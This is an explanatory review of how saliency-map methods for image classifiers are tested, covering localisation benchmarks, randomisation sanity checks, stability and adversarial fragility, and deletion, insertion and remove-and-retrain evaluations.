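LRP scored well at every layer, although other choices of its rules scored much worse. The main version resembled the mixture of rules that Sixt and colleagues examined. With that mixture, the class can change the brightness of a region of the map but not the details within it, and a grid with four large quarters tests only the brightness.

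The grid test does not fully solve the problem of context either. In one example, two quarters contained dogs of different breeds, and covering the second dog changed the score for the first. A map that marked both dogs would have been correct but would have lost points.

Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version, called DiFull, which passes each quarter through the network separately and gives it its own classifier. Each class score depends on only one quarter, so any importance that a map assigns to the others must be wrong. They put the same class in two opposite corners and explained the score from only one. Grad-CAM marked both corners because it applied the averaged gradient to both.

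Methods that use each location's own gradient did almost perfectly, but this follows from their formulas, since the gradient in a disconnected quarter is exactly zero. The test did not include NormGrad, which would pass for the same reason. Passing shows that a method avoids one definite error, but not whether its map ranks locations correctly within the quarter that matters.

### Finer maps from larger pictures

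The last convolutional layer of a ResNet has only 49 locations for a picture of 50,176 pixels. As Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, point out, interpolation therefore produces 99.9% of the values in a Grad-CAM map. Their solution is to enlarge the picture before it enters the network:

1. They enlarge the picture in seven steps, up to about 1,000 pixels wide.
2. They record the last layer's activations and gradients for each copy and discard any copy for which the predicted class changes.
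3. They resize these to the original picture and average the activations and gradients separately.
4. They multiply the two averages at each location, add up the channels and keep the positive values.

The resulting maps for ResNet-50 scored 94.2% on VOC 2007 and 88.8% on its difficult subset, well above the best results from 2020. On COCO, a larger collection where the centre guess scores 27.8%, they scored 69.9%, compared with 57.3% for Grad-CAM.

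The results on VGG16 were less impressive, at 86.2% and 76.2% on VOC. Jalwana and colleagues compared their method with NormGrad at a single layer but left out linear approximation with combined layers, which had scored 86.9% and 77.4% a year earlier.

One reason the paper gives for the method is that Grad-CAM loses detail when it averages the gradient over locations. That loss cannot explain the gain on ResNet-50 if the maps come from the output of the network's last block, because averaging the gradient loses nothing there. The gain would then have to come from the activations, which form a grid about 31 locations wide when the picture is 1,000 pixels wide.

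### When it helps to add an earlier layer

Another approach is to take the detail from earlier layers, as Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, did. *SVD-Fusion CAM* provides a rule for when this is worthwhile. A target that covers a fraction ρ of the picture occupies about

ρ × (the number of locations in the layer)

locations. The highest point of an enlarged map lies at the centre of one of them. If a target is less than one location wide, it can fall between two centres, and no formula for the map could then place the peak inside it. A target that is at least two locations wide in each direction always contains a centre. The paper therefore recommends adding an earlier, finer layer when targets occupy fewer than about four locations.

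The paper's own method also changes how each layer's map uses the gradient. It keeps only the gradient's few strongest spatial patterns, which places it between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. It then adds the last layer's map to one from an earlier layer.

On VOC 2012, adding the earlier layer raised the Pointing Game score by 21.4 points for objects covering less than 5% of the image, but by only 1.0 point for those covering more than 35%. On 859 brain scans with tumours, where the targets were mostly small, it raised the score from 25.8% to 43.3%, while Grad-CAM scored 19.9%. Pituitary tumours covered 1.4% of the scan on average, equal to 0.9 of the area of one location in the last layer, and their score rose from 7.3% to 27.7%.

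Adding layers did not help every method. With the gradient reduced to one number per channel, as in Grad-CAM, adding the earlier layer lowered the score on brain scans from 20.5% to 18.7%. Combined Grad-CAM maps had also performed poorly in 2020.

Size does not fully explain the differences in hit rate. Two other tumour types, gliomas and meningiomas, occupied similar numbers of locations (2.5 and 3.0), but the combined map hit 23.6% of gliomas and 75.1% of meningiomas. Meningiomas have sharp edges, whereas gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue, and the classifier may use changes outside the marked area. If so, a map that correctly showed what the classifier used would score lower on gliomas.

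Two other results from the same paper suggest that a map can locate objects better without being more faithful to the classifier. HiResCAM uses the exact gradient, so it predicts the effect of very small changes in the activations better than a version that drops part of the gradient. Yet that version located tumours slightly better at the same layer, with a lift of 2.19 compared with 2.02. LayerCAM, the best of the older methods in the Pointing Game on brain scans, produced almost the same maps after the researchers randomised the classifier's final layer.

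### Do larger models give better-located maps?

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested whether larger networks produce maps that match objects better, as they might if they learn more meaningful features. They compared 11 models, from a DenseNet with 6.9 million weights to a vision transformer with 303 million, on photographs of pets and two sets of chest X-rays on which clinicians had marked the diseased areas. For each model they computed five kinds of map, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM.

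The largest model did best in 11 of 90 statistical tests of the effect of size within a family of models. In another 31, the scores differed significantly, but a smaller model matched or beat the largest. The other 48 showed no significant difference. Most of the significant differences were small.

The relevance rank accuracy scores are easier to judge when compared with the share of the picture that is marked, because a random ranking of pixels would score about that share on average.

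| Pictures | Average share marked | Rank accuracy across models and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 29.7% | 29% to 46% |
| X-rays with COVID-19 | 18.1% | 20% to 38% |
| X-rays with pneumothorax | 1.4% | 1% to 3% |

Many of the maps were therefore little better than chance. This weakens the conclusion about size, because it is hard to tell whether one model's maps are better than another's when most maps nearly fail the test.

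Cedro and Chlebus also propose a measure that averages the share of positive values that fall inside the marked area and the share of negative values that fall outside it. Grad-CAM has no negative values, and they compare its scores with a baseline of zero. But a uniform positive map would score half the marked fraction of the image, or about 0.15 for the pets. Grad-CAM scored 0.16 to 0.23 there, so it beat a uniform map, but by much less than it beat the zero baseline.

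The most striking results are for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The best models ranked an X-ray with a pneumothorax above one without about 87% of the time, but their maps barely overlapped the marked areas. The four-location rule predicts this for Grad-CAM, because the average marking would occupy only 0.7 of a location on a 7-by-7 grid. But gradient maps have a value for every pixel, and their overlap was still only 3.3% at best. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may use signs elsewhere in the X-ray. Noise in the gradient could also be responsible, and the overlap scores do not show which explanation is correct.

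### Chest X-rays and human markings

The markings are uncertain because experts may outline the same disease differently. Researchers can measure this disagreement with CheXlocalize, a collection of chest X-rays. *SHAMSUL* (2023) reports that two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined ten kinds of finding on 234 X-rays in one set and 668 in another. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) reports that three other radiologists then marked the X-rays independently. Researchers can therefore score both these three radiologists and saliency maps against the first pair's outlines. Saporta and colleagues introduced this comparison in 2022 and found that the saliency methods did worse than the three radiologists.

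As with the centre guess, a map of a chest X-ray can overlap a finding without reflecting anything about the patient, because the heart and lungs are in nearly the same place in every picture. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) compared maps with a baseline based only on position, using another collection, ChestX-ray14. The maps beat this baseline for only a minority of findings.

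ChestX-ray14 has only one set of markings, so this failure could mean that the maps are poor or that nobody could beat the baseline. The paper therefore used CheXlocalize to score three radiologists' outlines against those of two others, for 1,294 pairs of X-ray and finding. It also applied a position baseline to the three radiologists, by moving a copy of their own box and measuring how much of their score the copy could still achieve. The human score is not an upper limit for saliency maps, because the target is the judgement of the other two radiologists rather than confirmed disease.

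## Tests that change the class, the weights or the image

One can also test a saliency map without marked objects. The map should change if one asks about a different class or replaces the trained weights, and it should stay the same if one alters the image in a way that makes no difference to the network.

A method that outputs new random noise for every map would pass a test that only requires the map to change, and one that always outputs a blank map would pass a test that only requires it to stay the same. So a good score on one kind of test means little unless the method also does well on the other.

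### The most and the least likely class

Rebuffi and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one per class, and used VGG16 to compute two maps for each, one for the class with the highest predicted probability and one for the class with the lowest. In one example, the classes were Cardigan Welsh corgi and black widow spider. The picture contains no spider, so the spider map should be uninformative, and the rank correlation between the two maps should be close to zero.

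Guided backpropagation and Excitation Backprop scored close to 1 at every layer, so each method's maps for the two classes were almost the same. This agrees with the proofs that discarding negative signals in the backward pass can remove the influence of the class. Contrastive Excitation Backprop scored closest to zero. It subtracts a second signal, computed with the signs of the class's weights reversed, and this subtraction cancels much of what the maps of different classes share.

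Correlations were negative for linear approximation, for Grad-CAM and for a gradient map that sums the channels instead of taking the largest. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that summing lets each channel count for or against a class, and that the network has learned opposite relationships for the two classes. Suppose a single channel detects fur and has activations of 4, 1 and 0 at three locations, with a gradient of +1 for "corgi" and −1 for "spider". Linear approximation gives 4, 1 and 0 for the corgi and −4, −1 and 0 for the spider, a correlation of −1. NormGrad gives 4, 1 and 0 for both classes, a correlation of +1, because a norm is never negative.

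The test compares the maps for the most and least likely classes, which probably makes these correlations more negative than they would be for two classes chosen at random. In a network that ends with global average pooling and a linear layer, the values of linear approximation add up to the class score, apart from the bias. Choosing the least likely of 1,000 classes therefore roughly means choosing the map with the lowest total. That map tends to be most negative where the activations are strong, and the map for the most likely class tends to be most positive in the same places. VGG16 has more layers after its convolutions, so the sum is not exact there, but the tendency should be similar.

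Zero is also a questionable target. A spider map with strongly negative values on the dog is correct if fur counts against "spider", and random noise would score zero. The test is most useful for identifying methods that score near 1, because their maps cannot show why the network chose one class over another.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what a network has learned should change when random weights replace the trained ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and several small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

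In the main version, called cascading randomisation, they randomised the output layer first and then worked down towards the input, computing new maps at every step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They compared each new map with the original using rank correlation, with and without the signs of the values, and two measures of visual structure.

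| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The maps changed |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The maps hardly changed, even with every layer randomised |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | The signs changed almost at once, but the shape of the object remained visible |

(Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.)

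In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained new networks until they matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of those pictures. The networks could only do this by memorising the labels, and on new pictures they did no better than guessing. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not have explained any relationship between scans and diagnoses.

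Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in this test too. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still had positive values over most of the digit. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients maps again changed mainly in sign. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these two methods' maps of a network trained on random labels for genuine explanations.

Rebuffi and colleagues repeated the cascading test on a single picture of an Irish terrier and judged the results by eye. Their maps from linear approximation and selective NormGrad looked random once the randomisation had passed through the fourth of VGG16's five convolutional blocks.

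### How a map keeps its shape without the trained weights

Gradient times input is zero at every black pixel, whatever the gradient is. Suppose a digit image has 784 pixels, of which 150 are not black, and we multiply it by two unrelated random gradients. If we ignore the signs, the same 634 pixels tie for last place in both maps, and the expected rank correlation between the maps is about 0.98. With the signs included, it is about zero. This explains why Adebayo and colleagues could get opposite results from the same maps, since the signs depended on the weights while much of the visible shape came from the image.

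Edges can survive for a different reason, which Adebayo and colleagues showed by analysing a network with a single 3-by-3 filter followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Each pixel feeds into nine positions, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the positions where the ReLU is active. In an evenly lit area, all nine are active or all nine are inactive, so the gradient is the same throughout, but at an edge only some are active and the gradient differs. The map therefore traces edges even if the filter is random.

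They also showed that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps. Edges often fall on the object that the network recognised, so such a picture can look like a good explanation.

A map that ignores the weights could still reveal something about the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues accept this, but they would use such a map only for tasks where the architecture alone is informative, which excludes debugging a trained model.

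### Yona and Greenfeld's objection

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures may have caused some of these failures. In a picture of a single digit, a correct map of a trained network marks the digit, but a map of a random network may mark it too, because the picture contains nothing else. The two maps then look alike even if the method works. ImageNet pictures often contain a single centred object, so they may have the same problem.

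In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the trained network has learned and which pictures the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the difference between the two maps over several tasks t:

Σ_t (map of the network trained on t − map of the random network) × P(t given the picture)

They then built tasks in which only part of the picture mattered:

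- **Half digits:** a network had to tell whether a digit lacked its bottom half.
- **Digits and shapes:** some pictures contained a rectangle or a circle as well as a digit. One network learned to recognise the digit and another learned to recognise the added shape.
- **Pairs of photographs:** each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, but the correct label depended on only one of them. A ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of about 77%.

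In their examples of digits with shapes and of paired photographs, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation marked the part that mattered when the network was trained, but did not single it out when the network was random. Guided backpropagation can therefore reflect what a network has learned, at least when the network has learned to ignore part of the picture.

This narrows the 2018 conclusion but does not overturn it. Yona and Greenfeld present example maps for the reader to compare by eye, a practice that Adebayo and colleagues had warned about. Their averaged criterion is also lenient, because a single suitable task can make the difference nonzero, and they acknowledge that the test may then be too weak to tell methods apart. A map can also mark the espresso instead of the baboon by depending on which region matters, without depending on which class it explains within that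 region. On ordinary pictures, guided backpropagation still gave nearly the same map for the most and least likely classes.

### What the similarity scores measure

Binder, Weber and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the test can rank a method with noisy maps above one with clean maps, because two unrelated noise maps have a low similarity. They also found that the test's ranking of methods differed from rankings based on how well each method's maps predicted the effect of changing pixels.

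They also object that randomising from the output downwards leaves the activations in lower layers unchanged until the randomisation reaches them, and that strong activations tend to remain influential. If a layer with random, normally distributed weights receives an activation of 10 from one channel and 1 from another, the stronger channel makes the larger contribution in about 94% of random draws. Even an ideal map should therefore keep some of its pattern after the upper layers are randomised.

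NormGrad's pattern just before global average pooling depends only on the activations, so the maps from before and after randomising the final linear layer would have a rank correlation of exactly 1. NormGrad would fail the randomisation test there, even though both maps correctly describe the weight gradient.

In 2024, Hedström and colleagues suggested two repairs. The first is to average maps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The second is to replace the similarity score with a measure of how much more complex the maps become when the whole network is randomized. Another repair is to add control comparisons.

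*GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) used such controls on a weather-forecasting network. It compared the trained network's maps with those of five random networks, the random networks' maps with one another, and all the maps with the input. If a method responds to training, the trained network's map should differ from the random ones more than they differ from one another.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both passed, on 50 randomly chosen forecasts and on the 50 forecasts with the largest errors. The spatial patterns in the maps of one hurricane forecast were also almost uncorrelated with the input. Lucatelli and colleagues used Pearson correlation because most values in their maps were close to zero and would have inflated a rank correlation, as black pixels do in digit images. Their comparison kept the signs, so the result does not contradict the 2018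 findings, in which the signs in both methods' maps responded to the weights.

### Randomisation tests in 2026

Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, applied cascading randomisation to a MobileNetV2 network that recognises crop diseases from photographs of leaves with 99.4% accuracy. They compared maps for 40 pictures by rank correlation.

| Randomised part of the network | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
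|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| The same and the four blocks below | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails the test, because much of its map reflects the picture rather than what the classifier has learned. The sharp fall from 0.81 to 0.32 suggests that this part of the map comes from the lower layers. The gradient passes back through them, and while they are intact, which of their units are active still shapes the map. Saini and Manikandan also took absolute values before averaging, which removed the positive and negative signs that could have revealed a change.

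The comparison with Grad-CAM needs some caution because all 40 pictures came from the four apple classes, and pictures in this collection show a leaf on a plain background. Yona and Greenfeld criticise this kind of picture because a random network may also mark the leaf. The correlations were still 0.18 and 0.26 with the whole network randomised, which learned weights cannot explain. Comparing two random networks would show how much correlation to expect from the pictures and the architecture alone, but the table does not include this control.

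The test still affects how to interpret the same network's results on marked objects. SmoothGrad's highest point fell on diseased tissue in 62% of the pictures, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM and about 16% by chance. But diseased spots differ from healthy leaf in colour and texture, so a method that responds only to the image would find many of them without explaining the classifier.

Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, shows how much the result can depend on the similarity measure. He tested a small medical-image classifier that divides a picture into 196 patches and computes its own map of the evidence in each patch, without using gradients. After he randomised all the weights, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, but the rank correlation between their patch scores was negative. The top-ranked tenths of the patches in the two maps overlapped by 10.9%, close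 to the roughly 10% expected by chance.

Two unrelated maps can have a high cosine similarity if all their values are positive and similar in size, because the large shared average outweighs the differences between patches. If the values in each map have a standard deviation of about 20% of their average, the expected cosine is roughly 0.96. Angelakis's check used only four pictures from each of seven datasets, but this weakness of cosine similarity follows from its formula.

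*Playing the network backward* compares the backward calculations as well as the maps. It describes layer-wise relevance propagation as a probability distribution over the paths that relevance takes through the network from output to input. The Hellinger distance between two such distributions is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they share no paths. In cascading randomisation, the distance began to rise with the first randomised layer and levelled off near the value for a fully random network.

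The maps changed much less. On a vision transformer, the original maps from a standard version of layer-wise relevance propagation had a rank correlation of 0.45 with those of the random network, the highest of all the methods. The trained weights therefore affected the calculation, but reducing the paths to one value per pixel removed much of this effect. The paper acknowledges that the maps still fail the test.

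The distance between two calculations can also easily be large in a deep network, because the overlap between their distributions over paths shrinks with every layer. If the overlap at each step were 0.8, it would be 0.07 after 12 layers, which gives a Hellinger distance of 0.96. The measure can show that two calculations differ, but not much about whether the difference matters for an explanation, and someone looking at the heat map sees only the part that stayed similar.

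### Adding a constant to every pixel

Other tests change the image and check whether the map stays the same. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues added the same constant shift to every input and adjusted the biases of the network's first layer to cancel it. The adjusted network gives the same output for the shifted image as the original network gave for the original image, so they argued that the two maps should be the same.

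The three-pixel toy classifier shows how a map can fail. Its pixels have values of 0.1, 3 and 5 and weights of 2, −0.5 and 0. Adding 1 to each pixel raises the score by 1.5, and a bias of −1.5 cancels the increase.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, before and after | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, before | 0.2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, after | 2.2 | −2 | 0 |
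| Weight gradient of the loss, before | −0.08 | −2.36 | −3.93 |
| Weight gradient of the loss, after | −0.86 | −3.14 | −4.71 |

The gradient passes because it does not use the pixel values. Gradient times input fails, and the most important pixel changes from B to A. Integrated Gradients passes if the baseline shifts along with the pictures, because it uses only the difference between picture and baseline. With a baseline fixed at zero, it gives the same values as gradient times input in this classifier, so it also fails.

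Whether a failure matters depends on what the map is meant to show. Gradient times input estimates the effect of setting a pixel to zero, and zero stands for a different brightness after the shift. So the map correctly estimates the effect of a different change to the image. This can mislead readers, because software often shifts pixel values this way before they enter the network, and someone reading the heat map may not know which brightness counts as zero.

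The real weight gradient changes too, so a map of contributions to the first layer's weight gradient should also change. But after the first layer, the two networks have identical activations and gradients, so Grad-CAM, linear approximation and NormGrad pass automatically when applied at a later layer.

### Small changes that alter the map

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched for changes to a picture that would disrupt its map. They found that a change too small for people to notice could produce a very different map while the network still predicted the same class. Dombrowski and colleagues later showed that an attacker can choose what the new map looks like, with almost no effect on the network's output.

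These attacks work because a gradient can change quickly where the output hardly changes at all. For a small change δ in the picture,

change in output ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

change in gradient ≈ Hδ

where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the function curves. An attacker can choose a direction at right angles to g, so that the first term vanishes, and in which the function curves strongly. With a curvature of 1,000 and a step of length 0.01, the gradient changes by 10, but the output changes by only 0.05. If the original gradient had a length of 5, the change is twice as large as the map itself.

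A ReLU makes the problem worse in one respect. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, so an arbitrarily small step across that point can switch part of the gradient on or off. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed replacing each ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of the same function:

softplus(s) = ln(1 + e^(βs)) / β

Its curvature is at most β/4, so a smaller β gives a more stable map. *Playing the network backward* derives the same smoothing by making it partly random whether each unit passes a signal on or stops it.

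A gradient map that differs between two nearly identical images can still be accurate. If the network's gradient changes between them, a map that stayed the same would be inaccurate for at least one of them. Replacing the ReLUs only for the explanation also means explaining a slightly different network from the one in use. The alternative is to train a network whose gradient is more stable.

### Why stability alone is a poor measure

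A map that stays the same usually gets a good stability score, whatever the reason. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) compared methods on VGG16 by maximum sensitivity, the largest change in a map under small changes to the image, where lower is better. Integrated Gradients scored 1.07, while guided backpropagation scored 0.57 at one layer and 0.38 at another. Guided backpropagation was therefore more stable, even though its maps had hardly responded to changes in the class or the weights.

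In *Playing the network backward*, too, the version of relevance propagation that kept the most structure after randomisation had the best (lowest) maximum sensitivity on the vision transformer, at 0.17, compared with 1.29 for the plain gradient. Angelakis included random maps as a control, and they scored a perfect 1.00 for stability under noise, presumably because the same random map was used each time. A stability score is informative only for methods whose maps have already been shown to change with the class and the weights.

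### Training a network for stable maps

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* changes the training and leaves the saliency method alone. It begins with a bound for a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w · x), where H is now a smooth activation function. The gradient is H′(w · x) times w, so between two pictures x and x′ it can change only as fast as H′ does:

‖change in gradient‖ ≤ (largest curvature of H) × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

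For Integrated Gradients, the bound also depends on the slope of H and the distance to the baseline. The proof does not cover deep networks or ReLUs, whose curvature is unbounded where their slope jumps. It gives a reason to expect more stable maps from smoother networks, and the paper then tests this prediction.

The first change is adversarial training. For each batch, the software searches for the small changes to the images that raise the loss most, then trains the network on the altered images. The network learns to give the same answer for all images close to a training example.

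The second change adds a smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block. It blurs each channel, mixes the blurred channels with a 1×1 convolution, and adds the result to the original feature map. Because the original values also pass through unblurred, the block may make the network smoother but does not guarantee it.

The researchers trained networks on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). The table lists the results for gradient maps in that order.

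| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.9 / 90.9 / 96.3 | 79.9 / 80.5 / 70.8 | 80.3 / 80.8 / 66.6 |
| Sparsity (higher means fewer important pixels) | 0.54 / 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.74 / 0.68 / 0.53 | 0.73 / 0.67 / 0.54 |
| Relative output stability (lower is better) | 11.03 / 2.33 / 2.74 | 13.12 / 2.55 / 2.88 | 11.77 / 2.54 / 2.77 |

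Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them more stable under random noise added to the images. Smoothing made them more stable still, most clearly on ImageNette.

Relative output stability got worse with adversarial training. This measure divides the change in a map by the change in the network's class scores. Adversarial training is meant to make the scores change less, so the measure can get worse even if the maps are no less stable than before.

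Smoothing recovered part of the loss on this measure, but only 0.01 of the 0.22 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training still scored best on all three datasets, and the paper's main results show the same for Integrated Gradients. However, a later table gives a different Integrated Gradients figure for CIFAR-10, which would put smoothing ahead there. Blurring with a simple average instead of a bell curve worked better on ImageNette, lowering the score for gradient maps to 2.52, below that of ordinary training.

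The smoothed network was much less accurate than the ordinary one, misclassifying 33.4% of the pictures on ImageNette compared with 3.7%. The paper computed its map scores only on pictures that all three networks classified correctly, so they exclude the pictures the smoothed network got wrong.

The researchers also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each student rated maps from all three networks for 20 pictures on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which network had produced which map.

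| Question | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the map give enough information to understand the decision? | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Do you trust the classification, based on the map? | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Share choosing this map as the most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Adversarial training accounted for most of the improvement in both ratings, and smoothing added almost nothing to trust. Students praised the smoothed maps for matching the object better and containing less noise. These are judgements of plausibility, since the students could not check what the networks relied on.

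The maps in this study also led people to place more trust in a less accurate classifier. On both the clothing pictures and the CIFAR-10 photographs, the ordinary network made about half as many errors as the smoothed one, but its maps received the lowest trust ratings. A network with cleaner maps may still be easier to explain.

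## Tests that remove evidence or plant it

Researchers can check whether a map is faithful by hiding the parts of a picture that it ranks highest and seeing how the network's output changes. They can also build a dataset in which only one part of each picture reveals the label, so that they know which part an accurate network must be using.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test hides parts of a picture, starting with those ranked highest in the saliency map, and records the network's confidence in the class after each step. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the parts in the same order. The usual score is the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the average confidence over all the steps. Lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion.

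Suppose a network distinguishes cats from dogs, and a picture has four patches. The cat's head adds 4 to the cat score, its body adds 2, a dog in the corner subtracts 3, and a wall adds nothing. The total of 3 gives "cat" a probability of 95%, while a blank picture scores 0, which gives 50%. One map ranks the patches by their signed contributions, and another ranks them by the contributions' absolute values.

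| Patches hidden | Signed map (head, body, wall, dog) | Unsigned map (head, dog, body, wall) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 5% | 88% |
| 3 | 5% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 36% | 62% |

The unsigned map does worse because hiding the dog makes the network more confident again. It also does worse on insertion, averaging 82% compared with 89%. NormGrad ignores signs too, so it would probably score worse on these tests whenever a picture contains evidence against the class.

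Insertion produces the same masked pictures as deletion that starts with the lowest-ranked part, so the insertion and deletion tests check a ranking from opposite ends. Their results can disagree when evidence is redundant. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that responds if either of two features is present. Hiding the first feature changes nothing, so it appears useless in a deletion test. In an insertion test, the second feature appears useless because restoring the first has already triggered the response.

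Researchers often use the curves to support claims about a particular classifier. For example, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) combines them with Grad-CAM maps and weight randomisation to argue that its network relies on the signing hand.

### A masked picture is unlike the training pictures

Covering part of an image with a grey patch removes information, but it also adds something that is rare in training images. The network's confidence may therefore fall only because the image has become unusual.

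Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on pictures masked in the same way, accuracy reached 63.5%. The masked pictures still contained most of the information needed to name the object, but the original network could not use it.

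They also generated data with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and removed features according to the worst possible ranking, which put the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until only the four informative features were left.

### Average drop and its correction

Average drop is similar to the insertion test but has only one step. It multiplies the picture by the map, so that only the highlighted parts stay bright, and measures the percentage by which the network's confidence falls, counting any rise as zero. Average increase is the share of pictures for which confidence rises.

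A useless map can do well on both average drop and average increase. A map that is 1 everywhere except at one pixel hardly changes the picture, so the average drop is close to zero. Confidence may also rise by a tiny amount in about half the pictures, which gives an average increase near 50%.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* leaves out both measures because of a flaw that Zhang and colleagues identified in 2024. They proposed average gain instead, which divides each rise in confidence by the largest possible rise. With average gain, the nearly uniform map scores about zero. Average gain still relies on masked pictures, so it does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

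### Retraining on masked pictures

Hooker and colleagues' solution is called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. They train a network and compute a map for every training and test picture.
2. They replace the highest-ranked pixels in all these pictures with the average colour.
3. They train five new networks from scratch on the masked pictures and average their accuracy on the masked test set.

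Lower accuracy means a better map, because the removed pixels contained information that the new networks could not get from the remaining pixels. The table gives the accuracy on two datasets, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (pictures of dishes). SmoothGrad-Squared squares each of SmoothGrad's noisy gradients before averaging them.

| Ranking of pixels | Birdsnap, 50% removed | Birdsnap, 90% removed | Food-101, 90% removed |
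|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 51.1% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 56.3% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 58.3% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64.1% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.3% | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 33.0% | 12.4% | 8.3% |

Gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all did worse than a random ranking. Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered the new networks' accuracy by less than two points.

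The treatment of signs probably explains part of this. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed values, so the last 10% were those with the most negative gradients. If large gradients of both signs fall on the bird, this ranking leaves some of the most informative pixels until the end. When they squared the values before ranking, so that signs no longer mattered, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did slightly better than random. The 2013 gradient map also ignores signs, so the squared result is the fairer test of it.

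Signs don't explain SmoothGrad-Squared's huge lead, though. Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tended to remove whole objects, while the other maps removed more widely scattered pixels. They left the reason for future work.

They did not test Grad-CAM, but two later papers did, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM was among the best methods and Integrated Gradients performed poorly. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods, while removing pixels as ranked by Integrated Gradients did not reduce accuracy until 70% of them were gone. The researchers suspected that smoothness gave Grad-CAM an advantage. When they smoothed their own map, it performed as well as Grad-CAM.

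### ROAR rewards blurry maps

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) tested this suspicion with two rankings that ignore the network. One removed random single pixels, and the other removed one random rectangle of the same total area. On a collection of bird photographs, networks retrained with half of each picture removed reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed a rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62% and 5%. A network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing part such as the bird's head.

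They then blurred maps before using them, or replaced each value with the largest in its neighbourhood. These changes improved the ROAR score in 74 to 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three datasets, nine maps and three amounts of removal. Grad-CAM did not clearly improve, presumably because its maps are already coarse.

Song and colleagues also proved that blurring cannot add information about the network to a map. This follows from the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal without further access to its source cannot add information about that source. The theorem alone doesn't show that the improvement is spurious. Averaging noisy measurements adds no information either, yet the average can be closer to the truth than any single measurement. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of a bias, because it contains no signal to denoise.

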